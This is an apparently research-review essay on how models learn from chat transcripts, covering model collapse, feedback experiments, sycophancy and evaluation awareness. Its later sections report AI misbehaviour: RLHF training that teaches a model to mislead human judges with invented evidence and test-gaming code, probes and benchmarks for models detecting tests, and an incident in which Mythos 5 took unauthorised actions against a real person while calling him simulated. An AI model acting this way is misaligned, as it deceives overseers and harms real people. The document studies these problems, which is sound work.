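A model that learns from a transcript can't ask a different question next. The later model may infer that the driver could have been at the wrong bridge, but if nobody asked her which one she meant, the transcript doesn't contain the answer. Thousands of similar chats are a partial substitute, since in some of them the assistant did ask. But assistants probably ask mostly when a driver seems unsure, and an unsure driver's answer is a poor guide to what this one would have said. More transcripts of the same kind won't fix this, just as records of another million mornings wouldn't settle whether the traffic warnings work.

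### Copies of copies

Models write about half of every transcript, so a developer who trains on transcripts trains partly on model output. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied models that each learn from the output of the one before, and called the resulting decline *model collapse*. The models lose rare items first, and later their output narrows until it hardly resembles the original data. Errors build up because a finite sample misses things, a model may be too simple to fit the data, and training may not find the best fit.

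Sampling alone is enough to cause it. Suppose we draw 100 numbers from a bell curve, fit a new bell curve to them, discard them, draw 100 more from the new curve, and repeat. The usual way to fit the curve is maximum likelihood, which picks the curve that makes the sample most probable. On average, this slightly underestimates the variance, a measure of how spread out the numbers are, because it calculates the spread around the sample's own average, and a sample lies closer to its own average than to the true one. With n numbers per round, the expected variance is multiplied by (n − 1)/n each round, or 0.99 here. After 100 rounds, it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, of its original value.

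A standard correction, dividing by n − 1 instead of n, removes the underestimate and keeps the expected variance constant, but the curve still collapses. Something similar happens to gamblers whose money grows or shrinks by half on each coin toss. Their expected wealth never changes, but one win and one loss leave a gambler with 75 percent of what he had. Nearly all of them end up with almost nothing, while a few very lucky ones keep the average up.

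Shumailov and colleagues prove that, with the corrected estimate, the variance tends to zero with probability 1. The expected squared distance between the fitted curve and the original data also grows without limit, because the average drifts away from its original value. The original data must have some spread but need not follow a bell curve. The theorem assumes that the sample size stays fixed and that each model trains only on the newest model's output. *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) fixes a wrong symbol in the article's original statement of this last condition.

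Collapse can take a long time because real training sets are enormous. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the bell curve takes roughly as many rounds to collapse as there are numbers in each sample. The paper also studies the loss of words when each round draws the same number of words independently, sets every word's probability to its share of that sample, and discards all earlier text. A word that occurs λ times in the original text then survives k rounds with probability at least 1 − e^(−λ/k). A word that occurs 1,000 times is almost certain to last 100 rounds, while one that occurs once has more than a one-in-three chance of being permanently lost in the next round.

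When models learn only from models, the first facts they lose are those with a single source, which may include the closure the driver reported.

Shumailov and colleagues also tried this with OPT-125m, a small language model that they trained further on Wikipedia text. Each version wrote the training text for the next. When they kept none of the original text, the models still learned part of the task but got worse at it. Given a passage about church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they mixed in a random tenth of the original text each time, performance fell only a little.

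### Keeping the originals

Developers don't usually throw away their old data, so Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data each round with adding to them. Their theorem is about linear regression, which predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of d inputs. Each round contributes T data points, and the outputs contain random noise with variance σ². If the new data replace the old, the error after n rounds, beyond the noise that nobody could predict, is

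σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n.

If the new data join the old, it is

σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64. After 100 rounds, the error is 100 times the first model's if new data replace the old, but only about 1.6 times if new data are added to the old. Adding data limits the error because the data from round i make up only 1/i of the total when they arrive, so their noise adds to the squared error in proportion to 1/i². The theorem assumes normally distributed, independent inputs with equal variance and at least d + 2 data points per round. It also assumes that every round uses the same inputs, with new outputs from the latest model.

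Their experiments mostly agree with this. Small language models trained on children's stories got worse when new stories replaced the old ones, even if the number of stories grew each round, but not when the new stories were added to the old ones. Models that generated pictures of faces did get worse when the data accumulated, though slowly, and stopped producing details such as glasses.

But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories. The experiment shows that keeping a collection stops models from drifting away from that collection, which could itself be wrong about everything. If every story in it had described a closed bridge as open, models trained with those stories kept in the data would have gone on describing it as open. The model-made data in the theorem don't improve on the first model either, though they do only limited harm.

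*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) argues that adding model output to real data, instead of replacing the real data with it, helps in the same way for many kinds of statistical model. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' setting, if a developer keeps no real data, increasing each round's sample in proportion to the number of rounds so far only slows the decline. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) finds that samples that grow faster than this can prevent collapse when the learner is estimating a fixed set of numbers. *ForTIFAI* (2025) reports that a changed training objective reduced collapse in tests with Llama 3 and Gemma 3. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* predicts that a chain of learners can settle on well-structured data, though it studies linear networks, and the networks used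 in practice are nonlinear.

*Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1 percent of model-made data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This is compatible with the result of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who count only error that grows without limit as collapse, because a model's error can stay bounded without falling.

In practice, models also learn from other companies' models. In *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other’s Outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) consider several companies that share some data and each have some private data. Each company repeatedly trains its model on a mixture of its original data and output from all the companies' latest models. The theorems again concern linear regression, with fixed inputs and bell-shaped noise. If all the original data also follow the same true relationship,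 a company whose own data miss part of it can, under some conditions, learn that part from the others' output. Vu and colleagues found similar gains in experiments with language models, but the models' performance on shared tasks also became more alike.

If a driver reports that the bridge is closed and an assistant repeats this in a reply, other companies' models could likewise learn it from that reply. But if two companies' chatbots have been learning from each other's answers, using one to check the other is less useful than it used to be.

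The theorems don't cover the case where new real data arrive in each round. Gerstgrasser and colleagues leave it to future work, and Vu and colleagues omit it to keep the mathematics simple. The user's half of a chat can supply such data, and Shumailov and colleagues expect records of genuine human interactions with these systems to become more valuable for this reason. In the bell-curve example, if ten of the 100 numbers in each round are fresh draws from the original curve, the expected variance levels off at about 95 percent of the original instead of sinking towards zero, even if nobody keeps any old data.

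Unlike a driver at the barrier, a user who repeats what another chatbot told her is not a fresh draw in this sense. A developer who counts her message as human data is adding another copy of model output to the data.

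## Experiments on whether feedback makes beliefs more accurate

In theory, a model that trains on new reports from people on the scene should stay closer to the facts than one that trains on its own output. Experiments can test whether feedback makes a model's beliefs more accurate, and researchers have tried several kinds of feedback, including the results of the model's own actions, a listener's success in understanding it, people's ratings, and a user's arguments in a chat.

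To test whether feedback makes a model more accurate, researchers need a measure of accuracy that doesn't depend on the feedback. If they reward a model for pleasing people and people are then more pleased with it, the training has worked, but the model may be wrong as often as before.

### Acting in a simulated room

A simulated world can give feedback that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. In *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023) trained Flan-T5, a language model with 780 million weights, to carry out tasks in a simulated room it knew only through text. On each turn, the model read its goal (such as going to a certain object), a description of its surroundings, and a list of six commands, such as "turn left" and "pick up". It chose a command, and the software described the result. If the model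 reached its goal, it received a reward, and the training program adjusted the weights to make successful choices more likely.

The model reached its goals about 80 percent of the time after 250,000 steps and 90 percent after about 600,000. A version that kept almost nothing from pretraining was still below 20 percent after 1.5 million steps. Pretraining on text about objects and directions probably helped the model learn much faster from acting.

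Carta and colleagues also compared learning by acting with learning from records, on the single task of going to an object. One copy of the model acted for 400,000 steps and then succeeded 82 percent of the time. Another copy imitated 400,000 recorded steps by a model that had already learned the task by acting, and it succeeded 69 percent of the time. A copy that imitated a program that always succeeded reached 73 percent. Choosing commands at random succeeded 30 percent of the time.

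Imitating the trained model is much like training on transcripts, because the copy saw what another model did and what happened next but never got a response to its own actions. The copy scored 39 percentage points above random choice, while the model that learned by acting scored 52 points above it. Imitation therefore gave roughly three quarters of the benefit, though the margins of error on the imitators' scores are seven or eight points. When the researchers gave the objects invented names, the gap shrank to four points (74 percent against 70), which is too small to mean much.

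The trained model's records also contained its mistakes, just as a transcript contains a mistake when an assistant accepts a wrong correction. Carta and colleagues expected a copy that imitated these records to do worse than one that imitated the perfect program. It did worse by four points, but that difference is again too small to show that the mistakes were the cause.

What the model learned by acting did not generalize very far. It did well with objects whose names had not appeared in this training. But when synonyms replaced the commands, such as "move ahead" for "go forward", it succeeded only 12 percent of the time, up from 1 percent before training. In French, it reached the right object 2 percent of the time, far less often than it would have by choosing at random.

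A model that finds its way around a room must have some correct information about what its commands do, though success at a task doesn't directly measure belief. In the thin sense of "believe" that suits the bridge example, a model that believes something also uses that information when a question is worded differently. By that standard, the model had learned something true about the command "go forward" but very little about what moving forward means. Larger models would presumably connect the two phrases more easily. Still, nothing that happened in the room could correct the model's beliefs about anything outside it, such as where Burundi is.

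### Getting a message across

Children also get feedback from whether other people understand what they say. Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, tried to train a small language model with this kind of feedback. The model, the speaker, read a passage and wrote a summary. A second model, the listener, used only the summary to answer a question about the passage. The closer the listener's answer was to the correct one, the higher the speaker's reward. The listener's weights stayed fixed, so only the speaker could learn.

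A speaker could win this game by copying out the whole passage, so Stöpler and colleagues subtracted a penalty for length. The speaker's score was

(1 − λ) × reward − λ × (length of summary ÷ length of passage),

where λ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much brevity matters. In other runs, the penalty depended on how unexpected the listener found the summary's wording.

With no penalty on length, the speaker's reward went up, but its summaries grew from about half the length of the passage to over 70 percent. Once λ reached 0.5, the heavy penalty made the summaries shorter and less useful to the listener, and the speaker dropped small words such as "the". For example, with λ at 0.5, a summary half as long as the passage that earned a reward of 0.4 would score 0.2 − 0.25, or −0.05, so the speaker would do better to write nothing.

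Stöpler and colleagues hoped the game would improve the speaker's grammar, but it did not. When they started with a speaker that had only a little pretraining, the reward rose in none of the four runs, and the speaker soon produced nonsense. These failures are weak evidence against learning from communication, because the fine-tuning used only 240 steps and about half a million tokens.

Even a successful version of this game would provide little evidence about whether a speaker's beliefs are true, because the correct answers come from the passage. If the passage says that a bridge is open, the speaker is rewarded when the listener answers "open", even if the bridge is actually closed. The reward does favour accuracy about the passage, unless the speaker can exploit quirks in the listener, as earlier research found speakers sometimes learn to do.

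The feedback is more informative if the listener can see what the speaker is talking about. Beuls and Van Eecke (2024), in *Humans Learn Language from Situated Communicative Interactions. What about Machines?*, argue that children learn language this way. A child who hears "bear gone" as her toy bear disappears, and later "ball gone" as a ball does, works out what "gone" means. A model that learns only from text never sees anything disappear, and Beuls and Van Eecke think this is why language models make things up, have trouble working out what speakers mean, and need so much text. They accept that pictures and post-training reduce the problem.

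In one experiment, ten simulated agents, which were not language models, started without any words. They had sensors that measured features such as an object's area and number of corners. In each exchange, two agents saw the same few objects, and the speaker picked or invented a word for one of them. The listener pointed to the object it took the word to mean, the speaker pointed to the right one, and both adjusted their vocabularies. After a million exchanges, the listener chose the right object in 99.65 percent of tests with new scenes. One agent's word "demoxu" usually meant a small round object. The same method worked for chemical analyses of wine and for records of card payments.

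This experiment has the whole of Davidson's triangle, and it works because the speaker always points to the object it really meant.

Another experiment shows how feedback can correct a wrong guess. A tutor asks a learner, "How many blocks are there?" The learner can't understand the question, but the tutor then gives the answer, four. The learner searches for a procedure that would produce that answer from the scene. If the scene contains four blocks and four red things, counting either gives the right answer, so the learner may pick the wrong procedure. In later scenes the two numbers will usually differ, so counting the red things will give wrong answers and the learner will come to favor counting the blocks. After about 25,000 exchanges, the learner answered almost every question correctly.

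A single confirmation is therefore much weaker evidence than many confirmations in different circumstances. In a chat, for example, the user may write back that the directions worked, but they may have worked for a reason that had nothing to do with the model's beliefs about the bridge. The learner also had a lot of help from its designers, who gave it concepts such as colours and sizes, operations such as counting, and a tutor that never gave a wrong answer.

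Nobody can supply a tutor like that for everything people discuss with a chatbot, so developers usually train a program to predict people's ratings instead. Beuls and Van Eecke compare the danger of relying on these predictions to judging how busy a shop is by counting how often its door opens. The count is a good measure until the owner rewards the staff for raising it and they start opening and closing the door all day.

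### What people approve of

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured whether people approved of a model's answers separately from whether the answers were correct. The researchers gave a language model with seven billion weights a long passage and a question with two possible answers, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. They then trained the model to score well with a program that predicted human judgments. In one version, the program had learned from people's evaluations of similar arguments. In another, it had learned from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare replies from two models.

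For programming tasks, Wen and colleagues did not have enough human judgments to train such a program. They noticed that people usually checked code with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded a second model whenever its code passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This reward matched people's judgments almost as closely as people matched each other, and more closely than the code's actual correctness matched those judgments.

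Afterwards, 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Correctness barely improved in any version of the experiment, but approval rose, and people became worse at telling which answers and programs were correct.

| What the training rewarded | Rise in approval | Judgments that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers that people approved, before and after |
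|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Predicted preferences from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passing two easy program tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People had only two answers to choose from, so random guessing would have been wrong about half the time. After training on ratings of similar arguments, the model led people to choose the wrong answer more often than that. Before training, its arguments for wrong answers were sometimes irrelevant or switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, they were more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more convincing.

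People can't carefully read a passage of about 5,000 tokens in three minutes, so they had to rely on the model's argument. The experiment was therefore harsher than a careful review, though perhaps not harsher than ordinary use, where few people spend three minutes checking a reply. The models were also small, and developers have since released far more capable ones.

In a further comparison, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for being correct. It became more accurate, and when it was wrong it misled people far less often. The training method could therefore improve accuracy, and the earlier problem came mainly from what they had rewarded.

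The programming result suggests that automatic checks can mislead, because code can pass its tests and still fail in cases they don't cover. After training, the model's faulty programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote themselves. One of these programs passed 26.8 percent of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent but failed the first test an evaluator tried. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied even more on their tests.

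These results matter for conversation as well as for training, because people don't correct an answer they have accepted. People caught about 59% of the model's wrong answers before it was trained on ratings of similar arguments, and about 35% afterwards. A driver is partly protected, because even if a chatbot persuades her that a closed bridge is open, she will find out when she reaches the barrier. But someone who asks a chatbot to explain a contract may not find evidence of a mistake for years, and until then she has no reason to correct it.

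### Agreeing with the user

Shapira and colleagues proved that, under light training, ratings can teach a model to agree with users who are mistaken. They also tested stronger optimization for a reward model's scores, using best-of-N, a method in which a language model writes N replies to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score.

On questions where the reward model gave agreeing replies a higher average score than correcting ones, choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger set made the chosen reply agree with the user's mistake more often. On questions where correcting replies scored higher, it made the chosen reply correct the user more often. So the same procedure made answers more or less accurate depending on which kind of reply the reward model preferred.

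This effect can be strong. Suppose a fifth of a model's replies agree with the user's mistake, and the reward model scores every one of them above every correction. If the reward model picks the best of eight replies, the user gets a correction only when all eight are corrections. The chance of that is 0.8⁸, or about 17 percent, so the user gets agreement about 83 percent of the time.

Average scores are a poor guide when a developer picks the best of many replies, because the highest scores then matter most. Suppose half of a model's replies agree with the user and the other half correct the user. Every correction scores 1. Most agreeing replies score 0, but one in twenty is so charming that it scores 3, so agreeing replies average only 0.15. If the reward model picks the better of two replies, agreement falls from 50 percent to about 27.5 percent. If it picks the best of a hundred, there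 is a 92 percent chance that at least one is charming and the reward model will choose an agreeing reply, so a developer who had tested the method with only two replies would wrongly think it had fixed the problem.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any reply that agrees with a user's false belief. They prove that a penalty of the right size stops training from increasing such agreement while otherwise changing the trained model as little as possible. They did not test the penalty, but they cite an earlier experiment in which a similar one worked.

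Developers can apply the penalty correctly only if they know that the user is wrong. Researchers using quiz questions have the answers, but a developer who reads that the bridge is closed usually doesn't know whether it is. Penalising every reply that agreed with a user would teach the model to disbelieve the driver at the barrier. Correcting for flattery therefore requires an independent check on the facts, as does the driver's correction.

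Something like this seems to have happened in a widely used product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o after it became too agreeable. Shapira and colleagues cite the company's explanation that post-training gave too much weight to short-term signs of users' preferences. Their theory would predict this, but the evidence is one company's account of one release. The account includes no comparison in which only the weight on those signs changed, and it doesn't show how many more false answers users received.

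### Giving in to an argument

A user can also talk a model out of a true answer during a chat, without any training. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried this on 16 models by claiming that the Earth is flat, that the Apollo moon landing was fake, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, that evolution is false, and that 2 + 2 = 5. Eight models were available by October 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4. The other eight were newer, from February 2026, and included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

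The researchers offered no evidence for these claims. They appealed to friendship and trust, argued that a model can't know anything because it only repeats its training data, used its earlier concessions against it, and criticised its way of arguing. Every model eventually agreed with the claims. The older models usually did so within three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship were enough to get all eight of them to agree. Those appeals didn't work on some of the newer models, which agreed only after philosophical arguments or criticism of how they argued.

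The argument that a model can't check its training data would be no stronger or weaker if the Earth were flat, so a model that changes its answer because of that argument isn't responding to the Earth's shape. The driver's message, by contrast, did depend on the barrier.

Sokol and colleagues show that models can give in, but not how often they do. They counted a model as giving in if it endorsed the false claim or suspended judgment in at least one of five runs, so giving in once counted the same as giving in every time. They also did not test people in the same conversations, and some people might agree that the Earth is flat just to end the discussion.

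It is also hard to tell whether the models changed their beliefs or were playing along. After GPT-4o agreed that the Earth was flat, it explained that horizons are edges and that the sun circles overhead like a lamp. Drawing further conclusions from a claim is one sign of believing it, but novelists also do this with premises they made up. The researchers left out replies that openly treated the claim as hypothetical, though they acknowledge that a model might pretend without saying so. Either way, the weights did not change, so the model would presumably say in a new chat that the Earth is round.

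Companies have started to train models to resist this kind of pressure. Sokol and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that it trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic, and Anthropic's report on artificial training data about users who push back, which was made for Claude Opus 4.7. Such training may explain why newer models hold out longer, but we can't confirm this from the experiment, because the models differ in many other ways.

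### Accepting the right corrections

A model that resists every argument is not necessarily more accurate than one that accepts them all. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. Users then object to 100 of its right answers and correct 100 of its wrong ones. The model ends up with 800 right answers whether it rejects every objection or accepts them all.

If the model always gives in, it fixes 100 answers and spoils 100, so it still has 800 right, the same as if it never gives in. If it accepts 90 percent of the good corrections and 20 percent of the bad ones, it fixes 90 answers and spoils 20, ending up with 870 right. In an experiment that only tests false claims, the model that never gives in would score best, even though it learned nothing from its users.

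Belief-R, a benchmark cited by Sokol and colleagues, who did not themselves test whether models accept good corrections, gives models new evidence in a reasoning problem and checks whether they revise their conclusions only when they should. Even large models did little better than chance, sometimes changing their answers too readily and sometimes failing to change them when they should have. The result is from 2024, and newer models may well do better. The problems also state the evidence outright, whereas a model in a chat has to decide whether the user has any.

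Reynolds's test for independent checks, which counts harmful changes as well as repairs, would also suit a chat experiment. The researchers would need to know the right answer to every question and make sure some users were wrong. They would also need to vary the strength of a user's evidence separately from the user's confidence, because otherwise a model that gives in to insistence may appear to be responding to evidence.

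### What a better experiment would measure

The studies by Carta and colleagues and by Beuls and Van Eecke measure whether feedback helps a system act or communicate successfully in an environment built for it. Wen and colleagues measure truth and approval separately, and find that training on approval can leave accuracy almost unchanged while making errors harder to notice. Shapira and colleagues show when such training favours agreeing with a user's mistake. In the summarising game, researchers measure whether a message is understood, and in the arguments about a flat Earth, they measure whether a model sticks to what it has said.

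None of these experiments directly tests whether reports from people keep a model's beliefs closer to the facts. Researchers could test this with facts that changed after the model's training data ended, such as which of several hundred roads are closed. In some chats, the model would hear from a person who had just looked at the road, in others from someone who was guessing, and in the rest it would get no report. The researchers would then ask the model whether the road is closed, along with questions that depend on the answer, such as how long a journey will take.

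Researchers could train a new model on the transcripts and ask it the same questions, then ask again after some of the roads had reopened. This would show how much of each correction survived training and how long it stayed true. The people who guess matter because without them, a model that believed everybody would get a perfect score.

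## Whether models can tell that an exchange is live

A driver's report that a road is closed goes out of date, so a model reading it needs some idea of whether the driver is writing now or wrote months ago. The model can't prove which from the text, but it might still guess well. Most of the research is about a related question: whether a conversation comes from a test or from ordinary use.

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) gave an early statement of the question in *Taken out of context*. They say a model has *situational awareness* if it knows in detail how developers train, test and release models like it, can recognise which of these stages it is in, and knows that all this applies to itself. To explain the last condition, they imagine Brad Pitt waking up with amnesia and reading in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine. He won't look for the medicine until he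 realises he might be Brad Pitt.

Berglund and colleagues note that training and testing may look identical to a model, so their definition requires the model to recognise which stage it is in only when this is possible.

"Taken out of context: On measuring situational awareness in LLMs" tested one ingredient of situational awareness, the ability to use a fact from training when nothing in the context mentions it. The researchers trained models on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as one called Pangolin that answers in German. They then asked the models how Pangolin would reply to an ordinary question in English. The models succeeded only when the training text worded each description in many different ways, and larger models did better. A model could use the same ability to recognise a safety test described in a research paper it was trained on. It could also learn from its training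 text that developers train on old chats, but this would not tell it whether its current exchange is a replay of one.

### Signals inside the model

A model might register that it is in a test without mentioning it, so some researchers look at its internal numbers. A language model processes text in a series of steps called layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) recorded these lists in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They averaged the lists separately for text that pointed to testing and text that pointed to *deployment* (use by the public), then subtracted one average from the other. The result, called a probe, scores how test-like the model's internal numbers are for any new text.

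Researchers usually report the accuracy of such scores as an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a more test-like score than a randomly chosen piece of ordinary use. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. The best probe reached 0.83, but Nguyen and colleagues had picked it from 80 layers using the same data, which probably inflates its score a little. A simpler probe reached 0.82, compared with 0.58 for a rule based only on prompt length.

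The probe also mistook some real users' questions for tests. These questions looked like exam problems, such as how to find the numbers that appear only once in a list. It flagged every prompt in a safety test about insider trading but only 37 percent of the prompts in a test about lying, perhaps because the lying prompts were short and described lifelike situations.

More recently, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found similar signals in six models whose weights anyone can download. In each model, a probe on at least one layer could distinguish honesty-test questions from real users' messages with an AUROC above 0.7. On the honesty test, at least 93.9 percent of each model's replies contained no sign that the model suspected a test. The replies that did contain such signs did not reliably get the most test-like probe scores. A model's failure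 to mention a test is therefore poor evidence that it has not detected one.

Heidari and colleagues also had copies of one family of models, Olmo 3, from several stages of training. The signal was already there after pretraining and became clearer after training on example answers. A model that has only been pretrained has never had a user, so it must have learned that exam questions and people's requests are different kinds of writing, rather than learning the signal by comparing live conversations with other text.

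This difference may be fairly easy to pick up. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) examines 35 models and reports that a probe reached an AUROC of 0.86 in a Llama model with only about a billion weights. The signal was usually strongest in the first half of a model's layers. Adding it at a single layer in three models hardly changed their behaviour, so a probe can find information that has little effect on what a model does.

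Nguyen and colleagues instructed Llama to do badly on a set of questions, and its accuracy fell from 58.6 percent to 15.6 percent. Shifting its internal activations along the probe's direction recovered less than 5 percent of the loss, while adding a short note to the prompt suggesting that it was in deployment recovered 83 percent. But someone running a test could also write such a note.

### Asking the model

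Researchers can also ask a model directly whether an exchange is live. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of ordinary use, including chats and programming sessions. They showed a model each transcript, then asked a question such as whether the interaction came from a test suite or a real user. The wording that worked best for one model could fail with another, so they chose up to five questions for each model from a list of twenty. A transcript's score was the share of these questions that the model answered with "evaluation".

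The twelve models tested had AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, and each company's newest model in the test beat its older ones, so models released since may do better still.

The false alarms were much more common than these figures suggest. In one part of the study, six models judged programming sessions from ordinary use, in which various models had been the assistant. They wrongly answered "evaluation" 41 percent of the time when Claude Opus was the assistant, 53 percent when a GPT model was, and 60 percent when a Gemini model was. The difference came mainly from the assistants' writing style, which depends on the model and not on whether the user was real.

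An AUROC can be high even if a model leans towards calling everything a test, because it depends only on whether tests score higher than real sessions. If nearly every test scores 0.9 and nearly every real session scores 0.6, the AUROC is close to 1. Li and colleagues acknowledge that asking about tests may also make a model more suspicious.

False alarms matter most when tests are rare. In another part of the study, three of the newest models answered "evaluation" more than 83 percent of the time on a group of well-known tests. Suppose a model flags 83 percent of tests and 41 percent of ordinary chats, and one conversation in a hundred is a test. Out of 10,000 conversations, it flags 83 of the 100 tests and 4,059 of the 9,900 ordinary chats, so about 2 percent of its flags are right. A model that always assumed ordinary use would be right 99 percent of the time. This is only an illustration,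 because the two rates come from different sets of questions and models, but it shows why a suspicion of being tested deserves little weight in ordinary use, even from a model with a good AUROC.

Tests and ordinary use also tend to involve different tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, removed this difference by basing its tests on logs of its own staff using Claude Code (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). Its researchers summarised what each person had wanted, then had a Claude model do the same task while a second model played the user and made up the results of every command. Afterwards, they showed Claude models a real session and a simulated one and asked which was the test. Most of the models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62 percent of the time.

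The same models were better at telling tests from ordinary use when the simulated tasks were opportunities to sabotage safety research, which people seldom bring to a programming assistant. Much of their success therefore seems to come from how unusual the task is. A driver's question about a bridge doesn't help a model tell the difference, because a tester could ask exactly the same thing.

### Tests and replays

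Even a model that could always recognize a test could not tell from that alone whether an exchange is live, because a test can be live and a recording can come from ordinary use.

| | The next message can depend on the model's reply | The text is already fixed |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary use** | A driver at the barrier asks for another route | A later model trains on the driver's chat |
| **Test** | A second model plays a driver and makes up its lines as it goes | A developer replays a prepared chat and scores the last answer |

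The studies test whether models can distinguish the rows of this table, but whether an exchange is live depends on the column. Every example of ordinary use in the benchmark by Li and colleagues was a stored transcript, whose user had left long before the judging model read it. One of the benchmark's questions is whether the interaction appears to take place "in a live deployment environment". If the transcript were the driver's, the benchmark would count "live" as the correct answer, even though the driver was no longer waiting for a reply. A model could therefore answer every such question correctly without being able to tell a live exchange from a stored transcript.

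These results show that models can detect where a text came from when its origin leaves traces. Stored chats may carry traces like missing names and addresses. To test this, researchers could show a model live chats and stored chats that a developer had prepared for training, with the same mix of topics in both, and measure how well the model tells them apart. A developer who wanted stored chats to pass for live ones would then know what to fix.

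### Real or simulated

A model that uses tools also has to judge whether the results are real. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had reached real organisations' systems during security tests. Usually the models were mistaken about whether the systems in front of them were real, according to a company statement quoted in Financial Express' *How Anthropic’s Claude AI ‘gained unauthorised access’ to 3 organisations*.

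In a similar incident at AISI that month, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions against a real person while stating that the person was simulated. AISI later recreated the situation in a safe simulation and asked the model whether the person was real (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*). It often gave bad reasons for answering no. For example, the person's software project contained a file of instructions for an AI assistant, and the model took this as a sign that the person was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid reasons that AISI found favoured "simulated", the answer that would have let the model continue its task.

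They then added evidence that the person was real to the model's notes on its earlier work. After an average of about four additions, the model usually said, when asked, that a real person would be harmed. But it continued the task in every run, even with sixteen additions. The thin sense of "believe" that suits the bridge example doesn't fit this result well, because Mythos 5 used the information to answer a question but not to decide what to do. Researchers who only ask models where they are could miss this difference.

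The opposite mistake was also common. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 invented security exercises in which another model made up everything the tools returned, including what seemed to be responses from well-known websites. In their written reasoning, most of the models treated these websites as real more often than as simulated. In one run, Mythos 5 concluded that it was connected to the real GitHub, a site where programmers share code, reasoning that the site had presented a genuine security certificate that no test could possess. But the model had only read a tool's report of the certificate, and the simulator had written that report. In another run, Opus 5 considered that a successful check might itself be made up.

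In 89 percent of its runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning correctly stated that the tool results were fabricated, compared with 24 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and fewer than 10 percent for the other models. The exercises contained no real tools for comparison, so these rates don't show whether Astra can tell simulated results from real ones. A model that called all tool results fabricated would have been right in every run. This is a real concern because Järviniemi and colleagues mention that some models state that they are in a simulation even in deployment.

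### What year is it?

One anecdote of a model going wrong in ordinary use comes from November 2025, when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to persuade Google's Gemini 3 that the year was 2025. The model rejected the evidence he gave it until its search tool was on.

In February 2026, another user published extracts from the reasoning of Gemini 3.0 Pro, which did have search results. Asked who led the US Department of War, it found news stories from 2026 and called them a sign of "alternate reality or satire". In answer to another question, it described real search results as "almost certainly simulated" and concluded that somebody was testing how it handled information about the future. It treated the correct date in its context as further evidence of a test.

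Outside information corrected the model in Karpathy's case, but in the other case the model explained it away. So a search tool can supply facts that the model may not accept as facts. Two cases are too few to show how often either outcome occurs, and people are more likely to publish strange conversations than dull ones.

The second user also reported that Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer eventually. It named the right person as head of the department, apparently by treating the news as part of a hypothetical scenario and answering within it. So a model can be wrong about whether its sources are real and still answer accurately, because the sources depended on the facts. The mistake could do more harm if the model had to act, just as someone who thinks a flood warning is part of a drill may repeat it accurately but not leave the house.

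Surprising messages were supposed to help a model recognise that somebody else wrote them, as with the driver who reported forty geese on the bridge. But Gemini, in its reasoning, treated surprising news as a sign of fabrication. This was a mistake about its own position, because the public can only use a model after the developer has stopped collecting its training text, so it should expect to encounter events that the text doesn't cover. If a company releases a model six months after the text ends and keeps it in service for a year, every live conversation takes place between six and eighteen months after that cutoff. A date in that range is slightly better evidence of live use than a date the training text covers well, because old dates are common in old transcripts.

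A date later than a model's training data doesn't prove that an exchange is live, since a tester can type any date. A model that accepted every such date without question would be easy to fool.

### A phrase reserved for honesty

Developers could help a model tell whether an exchange is live by giving it a signal that they never use to deceive. Lukas Finnveden proposes one in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* so that developers can make credible offers to AI systems, including systems whose goals conflict with the developers' own. Developers control what these systems read and often test them on made-up situations, so a system has good reason to doubt any offer it gets. The signal would be a particular string of characters, an "honesty string", and the developer would promise never to deceive a model in any context that contains it.

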